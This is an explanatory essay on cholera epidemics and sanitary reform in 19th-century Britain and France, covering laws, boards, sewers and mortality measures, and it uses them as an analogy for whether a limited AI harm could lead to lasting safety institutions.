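# Cholera and sanitary reform in 19th-century Britain and France, and whether a harm from AI could lead to lasting safety institutions

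## Cholera, sanitation and how longevity is measured

Cholera is an acute intestinal infection that people catch by swallowing traces of an infected person's faeces, most often in drinking water. It reached Britain in the autumn of 1831 and France the following spring, and returned to both countries several times. The last large epidemic was in 1866 in Britain and in 1892 in France. Over the same decades, both countries carried out sanitary reform, meaning the laws, offices and public works, such as sewers and water pipes, that supplied towns with cleaner water and removed their sewage and refuse. By the end of the century, people in both countries were living longer. The usual account is that cholera frightened governments into these reforms, and that the reforms lengthened people's lives.

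People also use that account in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who worry about AI expect little serious regulation until something goes wrong. They hope that a "warning shot", a limited harm or near miss that reveals a greater danger, would improve AI safety as cholera is supposed to have improved sanitation.

The provisional conclusion is that cholera was partly responsible for sanitary reform. The epidemics made reforms that campaigners already wanted more urgent, but some of the early response did not last once the fear had passed. Pipes and sewers lasted longer. They probably lengthened lives, though mostly by reducing deaths from everyday infections, and much of the gain came decades after the first epidemics. If AI followed the same pattern, a serious harm could lead to safety institutions, but it would not guarantee that they survived or worked.

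### The disease

The comma-shaped bacterium *Vibrio cholerae* causes cholera by multiplying in the gut and releasing toxins that make the intestinal cells pour out water. Gilbert's *On Cholera in Nineteenth-Century England* describes diarrhoea resembling rice water, violent spasms, sunken eyes and blue skin, then exhaustion and death, sometimes within 24 hours. About half of those who reached the stage of collapse died. The risk of death among everyone infected was lower, since many had milder cases that doctors never saw. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) cites an estimate of about 16 per cent for the type of cholera that circulated in the nineteenth century.

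Cholera spread through patients' discharges, which ran into cesspits, wells and rivers, where the bacterium can survive and multiply. Like typhoid and dysentery, it is a faecal–oral disease, which people catch by swallowing traces of infected faeces through water, food, hands or flies. Typhus, despite its name, is carried by lice. Faecal–oral diseases depend on water to very different degrees, which matters when judging what waterworks achieved. In a survey of historical outbreaks by the biologist Paul Ewald, reproduced by Davenport and colleagues, water carried 83 per cent of cholera outbreaks and 74 per cent of typhoid outbreaks, but under 2 per cent of outbreaks of the salmonellas that cause food poisoning.

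Franck (2024), in *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation*, gives more weight to spread from person to person, which Franck considers to have been as common as spread through polluted water. Cholera bacteria can live for six or seven weeks on soiled clothes, and French mourners handled both the clothes and the body at funeral wakes. Ewald's survey may overstate the share of outbreaks caused by water, since it covers only outbreaks whose source somebody identified, and a shared well is easier to identify than contact between people. But Franck's own evidence is weak. Franck points to the absence of any link between cholera deaths and the size of a French department's population, but polluted water could also produce that result, because people in a small town with one stream all have to drink from it.

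In 1831, almost no doctor in western Europe had seen cholera. It had long been endemic in Bengal (McNeill 1976), and it spread from the Ganges delta in repeated pandemics during the nineteenth century. The British government tried to quarantine ships from the Baltic, but merchants objected and officials enforced the rules poorly. The first confirmed British victim was William Sproat, a 60-year-old shipyard worker in Sunderland, who died within three days of calling a doctor. Doctors tried opium, bleeding and burning the skin, but these treatments were all more or less useless.

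In Paris the epidemic of 1832 killed 18,402 people within months, according to Morens's *Epidemiology is Born*. Newspapers printed the number of deaths every day. Rumours of poisoners spread, and mobs beat or hanged several men they suspected. The French called the disease the *peur bleue*, the blue fear, after the colour of the victims' faces.

Other infections killed more people than cholera but caused less alarm. Geoff Gill, a physician writing for the Historical Association, compares cholera with typhus, which was always present in the poorest districts and rare among the people who governed them. Cholera came suddenly and also killed well-fed adults. It was a shock, meaning a sudden harm that is large enough to draw political attention but that society survives.

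However, fear did not follow the number of deaths very closely. France lost almost exactly as many people in 1849 as in 1832, but Kudlick (1996), in *Cholera in post-revolutionary Paris*, writes of a "silence" in 1849, when the press and popular literature paid the disease far less attention. The second epidemic was somewhat lighter in the capital, infecting about one resident in 28 compared with one in 19 in the first. That difference seems too small to explain the change, which may instead reflect that people had seen cholera before.

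### The epidemics in Britain and France

The British figures in the table come from Davenport and colleagues, and the French national figures come from Franck. The 1832 count for Paris comes from Morens, and the 1849 rate comes from *Death in the time of cholera* (Kearns, 1989). A dash marks a missing count.

| Country | Epidemic | Cholera deaths, national | Cholera deaths, capital |
|---|---|---|---|
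| Britain | 1831–32 | England and Wales 21,882; Scotland 9,592 | London 5,275 |
| Britain | 1848–49 | England and Wales 53,293; Scotland 6,857 | London 14,137 |
| Britain | 1853–54 | England and Wales 20,097; Scotland 6,848 | London 10,738 |
| Britain | 1866 | England and Wales 14,378; Scotland 1,270 | London 5,596 |
| France | 1832 | 102,739 | Paris 18,402 |
| France | 1849 | 102,500 | Paris, about 19 per 1,000 residents |
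| France | 1853–54 | 142,749 (1854) | — |
| France | 1865–66 | — | — |
| France | 1884 | — | — |
| France | 1892 | — | — |

All these numbers are rough. Britain had no civil registration of deaths in 1831–32, so the count comes from voluntary reports by doctors who were seeing the disease for the first time, and many small outbreaks must have gone unrecorded. Gill gives higher totals for two of the later epidemics, 55,201 for 1848–49 and 24,516 for 1853–54, most likely because the lower figures leave out the early deaths of 1848 and 1853.

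After 1849 the British epidemics centred on London, whose share of cholera deaths in England and Wales rose from about a quarter in 1848–49 to more than half in 1853–54. Britain had no major epidemic after 1866. The French outbreaks of 1884 and 1892 were more limited than the earlier ones, and Franck credits local authorities who by then understood how cholera spread. *Modeling the spatio-temporal spread of cholera in France in 1892* (Perlant, Weill and colleagues, 2025) also finds signs that control measures worked that year, though transmission was about ten times higher around the major ports.

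### Bad air, clean water and sewage

For most of the century, the dominant explanation of epidemics was miasma theory, the belief that bad air from filth caused disease. The theory was wrong, but it fitted much of what people saw. When Robert Baker mapped the cholera of 1832 in Leeds, he found that badly drained districts had nearly double the mortality of better-drained ones. The rival "contagionist" theory held that the sick passed the disease on by contact. This implied quarantine, which stopped trade, so powerful people opposed it. Those who blamed bad air could instead recommend clearing dung heaps, emptying cesspits and flushing drains.

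Cleaning up a town involves supplying water to houses or street pumps, filtering it through sand before anyone drinks it, and carrying sewage away from where people live. The effect of removing sewage depends on where the sewer ends. A town can do any one of these jobs without the others, and the results can be worse than doing nothing.

London is the clearest case. By 1828 private companies were piping water to more than 150,000 households, much of it from the rivers Thames and Lea. The supply was large enough for wealthier households to install flush toilets. The authorities had banned household drains from connecting to the sewers until 1815, but once they lifted the ban, the toilets emptied untreated sewage through the sewers into the same rivers. The companies drew Thames water at low tide, when it was cleanest, but high tides still carried sewage back upstream. Davenport and colleagues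 conclude that sewage in piped water caused most of the city's large outbreaks in all four epidemics.

Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who led the campaign for sanitary reform in the 1840s, knew that sewers polluted rivers but thought the harm "almost inappreciable" compared with that of leaving filth among crowded houses. His mistake about miasma mattered, although Gill argues that it made no difference in the end because sanitation was the remedy under either theory. Someone who believes that smells cause disease has good reason to flush sewage into the river and much less reason to worry about who drinks from it. The consequence can be seen in Hull, which in 1832 had a scanty supply of water from springs and moderate cholera. Around 1844 a new waterworks began drawing on a tidal river that also received the town's sewage, and the epidemic of 1849 was severe, even though the town was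 better drained than before. Birmingham had little piped water but plenty of clean springs, and it almost entirely escaped all four epidemics.

The surgeon John Snow argued from 1849 that polluted water carried cholera, but the value of filtering was disputed until the 1870s, when advances in bacteriology showed that sand filters purified water. For the years before that, a town's spending on pipes and drains is a poor guide to how safe its water was.

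### Measuring deaths and length of life

The simplest measure is the crude death rate, the number of deaths in a year per 1,000 people of all ages. *Coronavirus as the Possible Causative Agent of the 1889–1894 Pandemic* gives a rate of 22.0 for Paris in 1888. Kearns gives 23 per 1,000 for cholera alone in Paris in 1832, so cholera killed a slightly larger share of Parisians that year than all causes together did in 1888. The rate is "crude" because it ignores age, so a town full of young workers can have a lower rate than a healthier town with more infants and old people.

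Infant mortality is the number of children who die before their first birthday per 1,000 births. In Liverpool in the 1870s it was 217, more than one child in five.

Life expectancy is the average number of years a person would live from a stated age if the death rates of a given year persisted. Infant deaths lower it sharply. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 babies die soon after birth and the other 800 all live to 50. Life expectancy at birth is then 40, although nobody dies at 40, and a child who reaches age one can expect another 49 years. Some studies therefore measure life expectancy from age one. Life expectancy also differs from the average age at death, which Victorian reformers often quoted. That average was 17 for Manchester workers in 1840, but this does not mean that hardly anyone reached adulthood. Infant deaths pulled the average down, and so did the youth of the fast-growing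 city, since a population with many children has many child deaths.

The choice of measure matters especially for water, because cholera largely spared infants. In 1849 it killed about 800 people in Rotherhithe, the worst-hit district of London, and doubled the local death rate. Davenport and colleagues compared Rotherhithe with St George Hanover Square, the district with the least cholera, and found almost the same death rates among babies aged 6 to 11 months, 45.3 and 45.1. Breastfeeding explains some of this, and families may also have boiled infants' water or given them none. Cleaning a town's water could therefore have little effect on infant mortality. In England and Wales, infant mortality did not improve until after 1900, about thirty years after life expectancy had begun to rise. Kearns also warns against treating infant mortality as a precise measure of a population's health, because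 it depends so much on how families feed and care for babies.

The end of an epidemic can do little for longevity beyond restoring its earlier level, as the cholera of 1848–49 shows. The National Archives' *Prevention of Cholera* quotes a government report that compared the epidemic to a "foreign army" that had killed 53,293 people in England and Wales. The population was about 17.5 million, and in an ordinary year of that period roughly 22 people in every 1,000 died, or about 385,000 in total. Cholera therefore killed about 3 people per 1,000, equal to some 14 per cent of a normal year's deaths. If all the cholera deaths fell in one year, the crude death rate would rise from 22 to 25 and then return to 22. Measuring from 1849 would therefore show an improvement even if mortality in ordinary years had not changed.

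Preventing cholera altogether would have done little to raise longevity. The four epidemics killed 109,650 people in England and Wales over 36 years, or about 3,000 a year, which is less than 0.2 per 1,000 of the population. A reform that cut the death rate in ordinary years by 3 per 1,000 would have saved about as many people each year as cholera killed in 1848–49. Any lasting rise in longevity had to come from reducing the diseases that killed people in normal years.

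### Cause, duration and effect

The usual account of cholera claims that the epidemics caused sanitary reforms, that the reforms lasted, and that they lengthened lives. Each claim needs different evidence. Testing the first requires estimating what would have happened without the epidemics, including how many sewers would have been built and how much later. Some would have been built anyway, because towns were growing and reformers were already publishing reports on filth and fever. Testing the second requires following laws, offices and budgets for decades after the fear had gone. For the third, the evidence has to separate the effects of the reforms from those of everything else that was changing, such as diet and wages.

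Cholera disappeared from Britain after 1866, but that alone does not prove that clean water was the cause or that sanitary reform lengthened lives. Davenport and colleagues think better water was possibly the most important reason, though officials had also become stricter about quarantine, isolating patients and disinfecting bedding. National life expectancy barely changed between 1820 and 1870, a period that includes all four epidemics and the first generation of reforms.

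"Lasting" can also mean several things, because a reform can leave behind an office (a body with staff and powers), a duty or works, and each can lapse while the others continue. For example, Britain set up local boards of health during the epidemic of 1831–32, but most broke up soon afterwards because, as Chadwick put it, "the alarm had passed".

A legal duty can stay on the statute book and have no effect. France passed a law on unhealthy dwellings in 1850, but in 1882 a medical journal's report, *Typhoid Fever Epidemic in Paris*, stated that nobody had ever enforced it. Britain's Public Health Act of 1848 was largely permissive, meaning that it allowed local authorities to act but did not oblige them to.

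Works are the physical infrastructure of reservoirs, filter beds, pipes and sewers. Gill writes that nearly all British households today use water pipes and sewers from the mid-Victorian period. That must be an exaggeration, because much of the country's housing is newer, but many of the sewers are certainly still in use, even though the boards that ordered their construction closed long ago.

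## British laws and public works, 1831–1875

### The emergency boards of 1831–32

The British government began organising against cholera in June 1831, a few months before the disease arrived. It convened a Central Board of Health, made up mainly of London physicians, to advise the Privy Council, the body of royal advisers that could issue emergency orders. The Council had set up a similar board in 1805, when it feared yellow fever, and dissolved it within a year, according to Bastos's *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* (2024).

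The Board's first rules, from October 1831, drew heavily on old plague regulations. *Doctors, Reformers, and Demon Disease* (Phillips, 2013) describes how the authorities would take the sick to a separate house, or put up a sign reading "Sick" if the family refused. People recovering from cholera had to stay under observation for at least 20 days, and the Council warned that it might surround infected places with troops. A circular of November 1831, printed in a medical journal under the heading *Intelligence*, focused more on dirt and poverty. Districts were to appoint inspectors, who would each visit about 100 houses a day and ask about health, cleanliness and means of subsistence.

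About 1,200 local boards formed during the epidemic. The Central Board could only advise them, so much depended on local energy and money. Akehurst's *They say history never repeats, but it rhymes* describes York, where the board raised a parish rate to whitewash houses, clear refuse and run a temporary hospital. The hospital was far too small, and 185 people died. The board then dissolved. People later judged the drains from that time cheap and insufficient, and more than a decade later the town still lacked the washhouses and public baths it had agreed on in 1831.

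The Privy Council disbanded the Central Board in December 1832, and the law that had strengthened the local boards expired. *Intelligence, Correspondence, &c* (1833), a medical journal notice, welcomed the Board's end because it meant that cholera had ceased in most of the kingdom. Bastos writes that people at the time saw public health as a matter for emergencies, and the boards fitted that view.

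### Chadwick's report of 1842

Concern about the cost of poor relief led Chadwick to sanitation. In 1834 Parliament rewrote the Poor Law so that people who wanted help from their parish had to enter a deliberately unpleasant workhouse. Chadwick had helped to write the report behind the new law, and became secretary of the commission that ran it. In 1838 the commission published two reports by doctors on London "fever", a word that covered both typhus and typhoid. The doctors blamed miasma. They wanted lined sewers, plentiful water, street sweepers, wider roads and less crowded lodging houses, and they wanted graveyards and slaughterhouses moved away from busy districts.

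That list already included most of the later sanitary programme. The doctors drew it up in response to fever, six years after cholera had gone. Chadwick took up the subject partly out of ambition. Bastos writes that Chadwick resented not becoming one of the three commissioners, and used his political contacts to get a national inquiry into health. His report came out in 1842 and sold more than 100,000 copies. Two royal commissions then investigated the towns and the capital, and confirmed his findings.

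The commissioners' case for drains and water supplies was mostly economic. They argued that these would make workers healthier, so they would be more productive and need less poor relief. They also expected cleanliness to improve workers' morals. They aimed their case at property owners, who would have to pay for the works through local rates (taxes on property).

In Bastos's view, cholera had left a strong impression because it killed so many more people in working-class districts than in wealthy ones. But it had done little to change the minds of local officials. In Chadwick's report, one officer explained why his board had done nothing about a district full of fever. It had raised the same objections as during the cholera. The landlords and shopkeepers on the board did not want to scare off their tenants and customers.

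The campaign continued without another epidemic. In Plymouth, a Unitarian minister named W. J. Odgers led a two-year survey of the town's drains, water and refuse, and published the results in November 1847, when Britain had been free of epidemic cholera for fifteen years. In *Local Politics and Public Health in Mid-Nineteenth-Century Plymouth*, Brayshay and Pointon (1983) think that Odgers's survey stirred the townspeople more than Chadwick's had, because it described their own town as more overcrowded and unhealthy than Liverpool or Manchester.

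### The Public Health Act 1848

Lord Morpeth, the minister in charge of public works, introduced a public health bill in 1847 that failed, and he tried again early in 1848. His 1848 speech, printed as *Sanitary regulations* in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, is evidence against the view that cholera caused the resulting Act. Morpeth said that he did not wish to lay "any material stress upon the possible approach of the cholera", which he said would probably be a temporary evil. He had already revived the Cholera Act of 1832 to deal with it, and his bill was for the diseases that were always present. He accepted a sceptical reviewer's estimate that sanitary measures could prevent 30,000 deaths a year in England and Wales, about ten times the average yearly deaths from cholera over the four epidemics.

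By July the argument in the House of Lords had changed. Lord Brougham said cholera was making rapid progress towards England and begged the peers not to put the bill off for another session. Lord Lansdowne, for the government, spoke of "circumstances of peculiar urgency", according to Hansard. The bill became law on 31 August 1848, too late for any town to build a sewer before the epidemic.

A bill that failed in 1847 passed in 1848 as cholera approached, which suggests that the disease helped, but the bill had also become weaker. The 1847 version would have set up a central commission with three paid members, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported, while the Act created a General Board of Health with one. The Spectator also noted that in May 1848 the government agreed to limit the Board's life to five years and the following session of Parliament. Morpeth had wanted the law to cover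 all of England and Wales, but the final version left out London. I suspect that cholera got the bill through that summer and that the concessions made this possible, but there is no good way to separate their effects.

A companion Act dealt with cholera more directly. It replaced a temporary law on nuisances (the legal term for filth and other hazards) and let the Privy Council authorise the new Board to issue orders whenever a contagious disease appeared, as Lansdowne explained in Hansard.

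The main Act was permissive, and the text in the Irish Statute Book's *Public Health Act 1848* shows how many steps there were before it applied to a town:

- One-tenth of the ratepayers, and at least 30 people, had to petition the General Board. Otherwise, the town's death rate had to have averaged more than 23 per 1,000 over at least seven years.
- The Board could then send an inspector "if and when they shall think fit". Even a very high death rate did not oblige it to act.
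- The inspector gave 14 days' notice, held a public inquiry and wrote a report, and people had at least a month to send in comments.
- If the ratepayers had petitioned, the boundaries were suitable and the town had no local Act of its own on such matters, the Queen in Council could apply the law. In other cases Parliament had to approve.

The threshold was not very high, since about 22 people per 1,000 died in the country as a whole in an ordinary year. The Board could therefore legally apply the Act to many unwilling towns. But according to Hansard, a defender of the Board told the Lords in July 1854 that it had never done so without a request from the town's governing body or a public meeting.

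Once a town adopted the law, some measures became compulsory. As Morpeth described the bill, a local board would have to appoint a surveyor and an inspector of nuisances, make public sewers, require house drains, clean the streets and provide enough water. It could choose whether to pave streets, open parks or buy waterworks.

Uptake was slow. By early 1854, 284 towns had applied, but only 182 had completed the process by December 1853. Of those 182, 126 had made surveys and 13 had finished their main works, according to the Board's progress report in The Gazette from about that time. The legal process cost an average of £112, about a twelfth of the cost of a private Act of Parliament for one town. *Local Boards of Health in England* lists 196 local boards in England by January 1858. The two counts may not cover quite the same places, but they suggest that the epidemic of 1853–54 did not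 bring a rush of new applicants.

The towns that applied were often small or already fairly healthy. Brayshay and Pointon found that Birmingham, Newcastle and Hull kept the General Board out by passing or revising local Acts, which left power with the people who already had it. Such Acts could have little effect. Newcastle obtained one in 1846, but a doctor whom Morpeth quoted in 1848 reported that the council had used almost none of its health powers. In 1853 cholera killed more than 1,500 people in Newcastle.

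Plymouth resisted the Act for almost six years. Its population had more than tripled since 1801, and one street had 598 people in 23 houses. The town's death rate was just above the threshold even before the cholera of 1849, when it rose to 37 per 1,000. But the improvement commissioners, who in practice chose their own successors, tried to avoid the Act by passing two local bills, and they lost control only in 1854. Plymouth's delay suggests that a severe epidemic was not enough by itself to make a town adopt sanitary reform.

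### Chadwick's removal and the end of the General Board

The General Board's five-year term ran out in the summer of 1854, while cholera was spreading in London. On 31 July Lord Palmerston, the Home Secretary, asked the Commons to continue the Board for two more years under his control. He said dropping these arrangements then would be "something worse than madness". The Commons rejected the bill by 74 votes to 65.

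The debate in Hansard is mostly about Chadwick and his colleagues. Lord Seymour, who had been the Board's president, said it had tried to give itself a monopoly of London's funerals and had proposed to supply two million Londoners with water from the sands of Surrey instead of the rivers. He complained that its inspectors could enter any house and that it collected only evidence that agreed with its theories. Another MP, Joseph Henley, said the Board's friends seemed to want everybody either to be "cleaned by Mr. Chadwick" or to stay dirty. Richard Monckton Milnes replied that Seymour had not shown a single case in which the Board had abused its powers.

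*Private Property and Public Health Reform in England 1830-70* (Kearns, 1988) blames water company shareholders in Parliament for Chadwick's removal. They had a motive, and with a majority of nine, a few votes would have been enough. But Chadwick had annoyed others too, and Palmerston's list of them included local engineers and the men who made a living from private Acts. Palmerston also agreed that it had been a mistake to create a board that no minister controlled. All three board members had already offered to resign, and Chadwick's doctors had told him not to carry on, so he would probably have left whichever way the vote went.

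Central supervision of health continued after the vote. Three days later the Commons was discussing a grant of £12,055 for the Board and who its next president might be (Hansard). The John Snow Archive's *Testimony before the Parliamentary Select Committee on the Public Health Bill* shows that Benjamin Hall was president by March 1855. Hall had been one of the old Board's fiercest critics.

The second Board expired in 1858 without becoming permanent. One MP had objected in 1857 that a permanent central board would leave English towns in much the same position as Austrian ones (Hansard). The Board's medical officer, John Simon, moved to the Privy Council. The Commons had meant his post to be temporary, but the Lords struck out the word "temporary", which annoyed at least one MP (Hansard). A bill of 1859 let the Council have Simon inspect unhealthy places and report on them to Parliament (Hansard).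 This could embarrass a town, but inspection alone did not force it to build anything.

### London's water, the Great Stink and Bazalgette's sewers

London's sewers made its drinking water worse before they made it better. Most of the waste in a household cesspit stayed there until someone carted it away. Some might leak into a nearby well, but little reached the Thames quickly. Once flush toilets drained into the sewers, the waste went straight into the river, which supplied much of the city's water. Each newly drained street became cleaner and smelled better, but its waste made the water more dangerous for other parts of the city.

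Chadwick sat on the General Board and also led the Metropolitan Commission of Sewers. Bastos argues that its decision to discharge the sewers straight into the Thames aggravated the spread of cholera.

The Metropolis Water Act of 1852, passed three years after the second epidemic, banned companies from taking water from the tidal Thames and required them to filter their water and keep it covered. According to the Geological Society's *1852 Metropolis Water Act*, engineers and geologists had looked for other sources, but the companies kept the river as their main one. They had until the end of 1855 to comply, so for many Londoners the change came after the epidemic of 1854. One company had already moved upstream by then, and Snow compared its customers with those of a rival that had not. By 1855 three others had built works at Hampton, the first suitable site above the tide, according to Twickenham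 Museum's *Waterworkers*.

Sewage reform took longer. In August 1855, a year after the epidemic, Parliament passed the *Metropolis Management Act 1855*, which created the Metropolitan Board of Works. London now had one body that could plan drainage for the whole city, and in 1856 the Board appointed the surveyor Joseph Bazalgette as chief engineer. Its work then stalled when the government sent back its plan for carrying away the sewage. On 25 June 1858, a peer who lived beside the river complained that "nothing practical had yet been done" (Hansard), and the next day The Spectator reported that the Board was short of money.

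By then the Thames stank so badly that people called that summer the Great Stink. Parliament's new palace stood on the riverbank, so MPs could hardly ignore the smell. In July Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill to clean up what he called a "Stygian pool" (Hansard's *First reading*). One MP objected that the House was acting too hastily and that London's ratepayers should not bear the whole cost, since every town upstream also used the river as a sewer (Hansard). The bill passed within weeks. It let the Board build without needing ministers to approve its plans first, and borrow with a Treasury guarantee.

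Bazalgette's main sewers ran roughly parallel to the Thames. They caught the contents of the older sewers before these reached the river and carried them to outfalls well east of the city. The sewage still went into the Thames untreated, but far downstream of the water intakes. Akehurst gives a total of more than 1,500 miles of sewers, built over two decades for £6.5 million. That length must include ordinary street sewers as well as the main ones. Parliament had paid slave owners £20 million in the 1830s, so Akehurst cannot be right to call the sewers Britain's largest single peacetime expenditure up to then. Bazalgette made the pipes larger than London needed at the time, which is one reason they could cope as the city grew. Part of the East End was still unconnected when cholera returned in 1866.

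### Compulsory duties and cheap loans, 1866–1875

Parliament passed the Sanitary Act of 1866 during that last epidemic. The Act obliged local authorities to inspect their districts and deal with nuisances. If an authority did nothing, the Home Secretary could have the work done and charge it for the cost. This was a large change from 1848, when a town could avoid most obligations by not applying.

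The next reforms came without a new cholera epidemic. In 1871 the government combined its poor-law and public health work, including Simon's department, in a new Local Government Board. The Public Health Act of 1872 gave every part of England and Wales outside London a sanitary authority, and each authority had to appoint a medical officer of health. The *Public Health Act 1875* combined public health law in one statute, though it still left out most matters in London. It required authorities to build the sewers their districts needed.

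The 1875 Act also let towns borrow for up to 60 years, and they could get low-interest loans from the state. These terms mattered because a sewer costs a great deal to build and lasts for generations. A council that had to pay for one out of a few years' rates would face angry voters, even if the law required the sewer.

### The historians' dispute

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to cholera, and Phillips surveys the argument. Norman Longmate's popular history of 1966 gave a triumphant account of the "conquest of cholera". Michael Durey, writing in 1979, thought that the first epidemic hardly affected sanitary reform, because the emergency boards seemed to have worked well enough and people concluded that the poor needed better morals more than better drains. Phillips gives the first epidemic more credit, because its boards set a precedent and because some people were already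 recommending in 1831 what reformers would demand in the 1840s.

The precedent set by the boards of health of 1831–32 seems a rather weak cause of later reform. The boards provided a model, and ministers later revived their powers, but sixteen years passed before Parliament set up anything more lasting. In the meantime, reformers focused on fever and the cost of supporting the poor.

The dates alone cannot show whether cholera prompted these laws. Cholera came to Britain in 1848, 1853 and 1866, so any law passed between 1848 and 1866 was within about six years of an epidemic. What people said at the time is better evidence. It suggests that cholera was a reason for hurrying in July 1848, although Morpeth had played the disease down only months before. The 1854 vote is evidence against cholera's influence, since MPs rejected the health bill when the disease was already in London. The Sanitary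 Act of 1866 is probably the next best example of cholera's influence after 1848, at least on timing.

Typhus and the poor law better explain how reform got onto the agenda than cholera does. Officials who wanted to cut the cost of poor relief had a reason to care about fever every year, and they had staff to collect evidence.

Reform was slow mostly because of property politics. Kearns describes how the costs fell on local property owners, who also controlled local government. In Islington, London, a barrister advised the board of health that an order to clear a rubbish heap covered only the rubbish there at the time of the complaint. The magistrates also held tenants, rather than owners, responsible for filthy houses, and the tenants were too poor to pay for cleaning.

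A wider vote might have reduced the owners' influence, and Kearns cites Sheffield, where a broader local franchise coincided with more ambitious sanitary work. But rates hit small landlords hardest, and they often owned the worst houses, so giving them more influence could also have hindered such work. The Reform Act of 1867 gave many working men in the towns the vote in national elections. This may help explain the laws of 1872 and 1875, but not the 1866 law, which came before it.

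The smell of the Thames is the strongest candidate for what got London's sewers built. There was no cholera epidemic in 1858, and the Board of Works had made no progress in more than two years. But even here, cholera is hard to rule out entirely as a cause. Disraeli spoke of a "pervading apprehension of pestilence", and most people who heard him believed that bad smells caused disease. Londoners had lived through an epidemic four years earlier, and without that memory they might have found the smell disgusting but not frightening.

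### What lasted

| Reform | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Central and local boards, 1831–32 | Office | Ended with the epidemic |
| Cholera Act, 1832 | Duty | Expired; the government later revived it |
| General Board of Health, 1848 | Office | Ended in 1858; its medical officer moved to the Privy Council |
| Local boards of health, from 1848 | Office | Became sanitary authorities under the 1872 Act |
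| Sanitary duties under the 1848 Act | Duty | Applied only in towns that adopted the Act, until later laws covered the country |
| Ban on tidal Thames water, 1852 | Duty | Lasted; the companies moved upstream |
| Hampton waterworks, by 1855 | Works | Passed to the public Metropolitan Water Board in 1903 and then to its successors |
| Metropolitan Board of Works, 1855 | Office | Ended in 1889, when the London County Council replaced it |
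| Bazalgette's sewers, from 1859 | Works | Still in use |
| Local Government Board, 1871 | Office | Ended in 1919, when the Ministry of Health replaced it |
| Compulsory duties, 1866–75 | Duty | Lasted; a new Public Health Act replaced most of the 1875 law in 1936 |

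## French laws and public works, 1832–1914

### Health councils and the epidemic of 1832

Paris set up a permanent health office, the conseil de salubrité, in 1802, thirty years before cholera reached the city. It was a small group of experts who advised the city's administration. Chevallier, in *La naissance du Paris moderne*, credits the prefect of police with founding it, while Frioux (2008), in *Aux origines de la ville durable*, credits the prefect of the Seine. The central government appointed both prefects. The prefect of police dealt with filth, markets and burials, and the prefect of the Seine ran public works and most other city business. Chevallier thinks this arrangement is the main reason Paris kept a steady health policy through several changes of regime.

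During the epidemic of 1832, Paris added temporary commissions in its districts to inspect houses and streets. Other towns set up their own health councils, and a decree of 1848 extended these to the whole country. Council members were mostly doctors, pharmacists, chemists, architects and vets. They could only advise, and they met only when the prefect called them. The French councils lasted much longer than the British boards of 1831–32, but they probably could not do much.

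The first epidemic had a clearer effect on sewers. Bechmann (1900), in *Notice sur le service des eaux et de l’assainissement de Paris*, writes that cholera made people see the advantages of a general underground network for the first time. The city added barely 500 metres of sewer a year before 1824, and about 8 kilometres a year from 1832 to 1836. Bechmann was the city's chief engineer for water and sanitation and was writing for the Universal Exposition of 1900, so he had some reason to emphasize progress, but his figures for sewer length are probably reliable.

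Construction methods and street design had also changed. In the 1820s engineers found a cheaper way to build with masonry, which cut the cost of a metre of sewer from over 400 francs to between 80 and 130. From 1830 the city was replacing streets that had a central gutter with cambered ones that drained to both sides. Fear of cholera in 1832 may explain why Paris wanted more sewers, but without the cheaper masonry it could have afforded far fewer. The second epidemic did not have the same effect. The city built only about 6.6 kilometres of sewer in 1848 and 1849 combined, which Bechmann attributes to the political upheaval.

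### The law on unhealthy dwellings, 1850

That upheaval was the revolution of February 1848, which overthrew the monarchy and gave all men the vote. On 13 April 1850, France passed its first law against unhealthy housing. Sites & Cités (2022), an association of historic French towns, calls the law a product of the revolution, though it also notes that it followed the cholera of the 1830s. *1832年パリ・コレラと「不衛生住宅」*, a Japanese study of the first epidemic and slum housing, attributes the law more to cholera. It argues that the fear of 1832 had faded, and that the disease's return in 1848–49 showed how little anyone had done since.

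The revolution seems to have mattered more than cholera. The first epidemic caused more public alarm than the second, yet no housing law followed it, so it is hard to believe that fear of cholera was what moved the deputies in 1850.

The law let each town council decide whether to appoint a commission to inspect rented housing, and many landlords sat on councils or voted in council elections. Paris appointed a commission, but Bechmann writes that its opinions were hard to enforce and too often led to nothing. The medical journal that claimed in 1882 that nobody had ever enforced the law was therefore exaggerating, though perhaps only slightly.

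### Haussmann, Belgrand and the rebuilding of Paris

In March 1852 a decree on the streets of Paris imposed a stronger duty, requiring any new building in a street with a sewer to drain its rainwater and household water into the sewer. Older buildings had to do the same at their next major repairs, or within ten years at the latest. The decree did not cover excrement.

The following year Napoleon III, who had just made himself emperor, appointed Georges-Eugène Haussmann as prefect of the Seine. Haussmann's predecessor had lost the job because he was too timid about borrowing. Haussmann built wide boulevards through the old city, and his engineer Eugène Belgrand rebuilt the water supply and the sewers.

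Stephen Halliday, in Literary Hub's *On (and In) The Sewers (and Sewage) That Transformed Paris*, lists several reasons unrelated to disease why Napoleon III rebuilt Paris. Wide streets were harder for rioters to barricade and had room for cavalry and artillery. The new boulevards to the railway stations helped traffic and would let troops arrive quickly. The works gave jobs to unemployed men who might otherwise have rioted. Napoleon III had also lived in England and wanted a capital to match London's parks and grand streets.

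People complained about traffic and dirt in Paris long before cholera arrived. Chevallier quotes the architect Pierre Patte, who in 1765 described Paris as a heap of houses thrown together by chance, with filthy, crooked streets where carriages put people's lives in danger.

Property was another motive for the rebuilding, and health concerns helped the rebuilders pursue it. The decree of 1852 let the city compulsorily buy a whole property, not just the strip it needed for a street, if the rest was too small or awkward for healthy buildings. *近代フランスの土地収用立法とコレラ予防*, a Japanese study of French compulsory purchase and cholera, argues that ideas about public health became law between the epidemics of 1849 and 1854 and then influenced planning law. The decree fits that argument. But the people in the worst housing gained little from the demolitions. Sites & Cités writes that Haussmann cared more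 about beautifying the city than about housing the poor, who crowded into the remaining blocks and the suburbs while rents soared.

The influence of cholera is hard to separate from that of the fear of revolt, because the same people often feared both. Tomasello (2021), in *Il governo dell'igiene pubblica*, describes the 1832 epidemic as a crucial driving force behind plans to rehouse workers, but adds that these plans were meant to protect social order as well as health. Haussmann took office in June 1853, before the third epidemic reached Paris, which is slight evidence against cholera as the trigger for rebuilding the city. Napoleon III would probably have built the boulevards even if cholera had never come to France, but it is less certain that he would have brought drinking water from springs more than 100 kilometres away.

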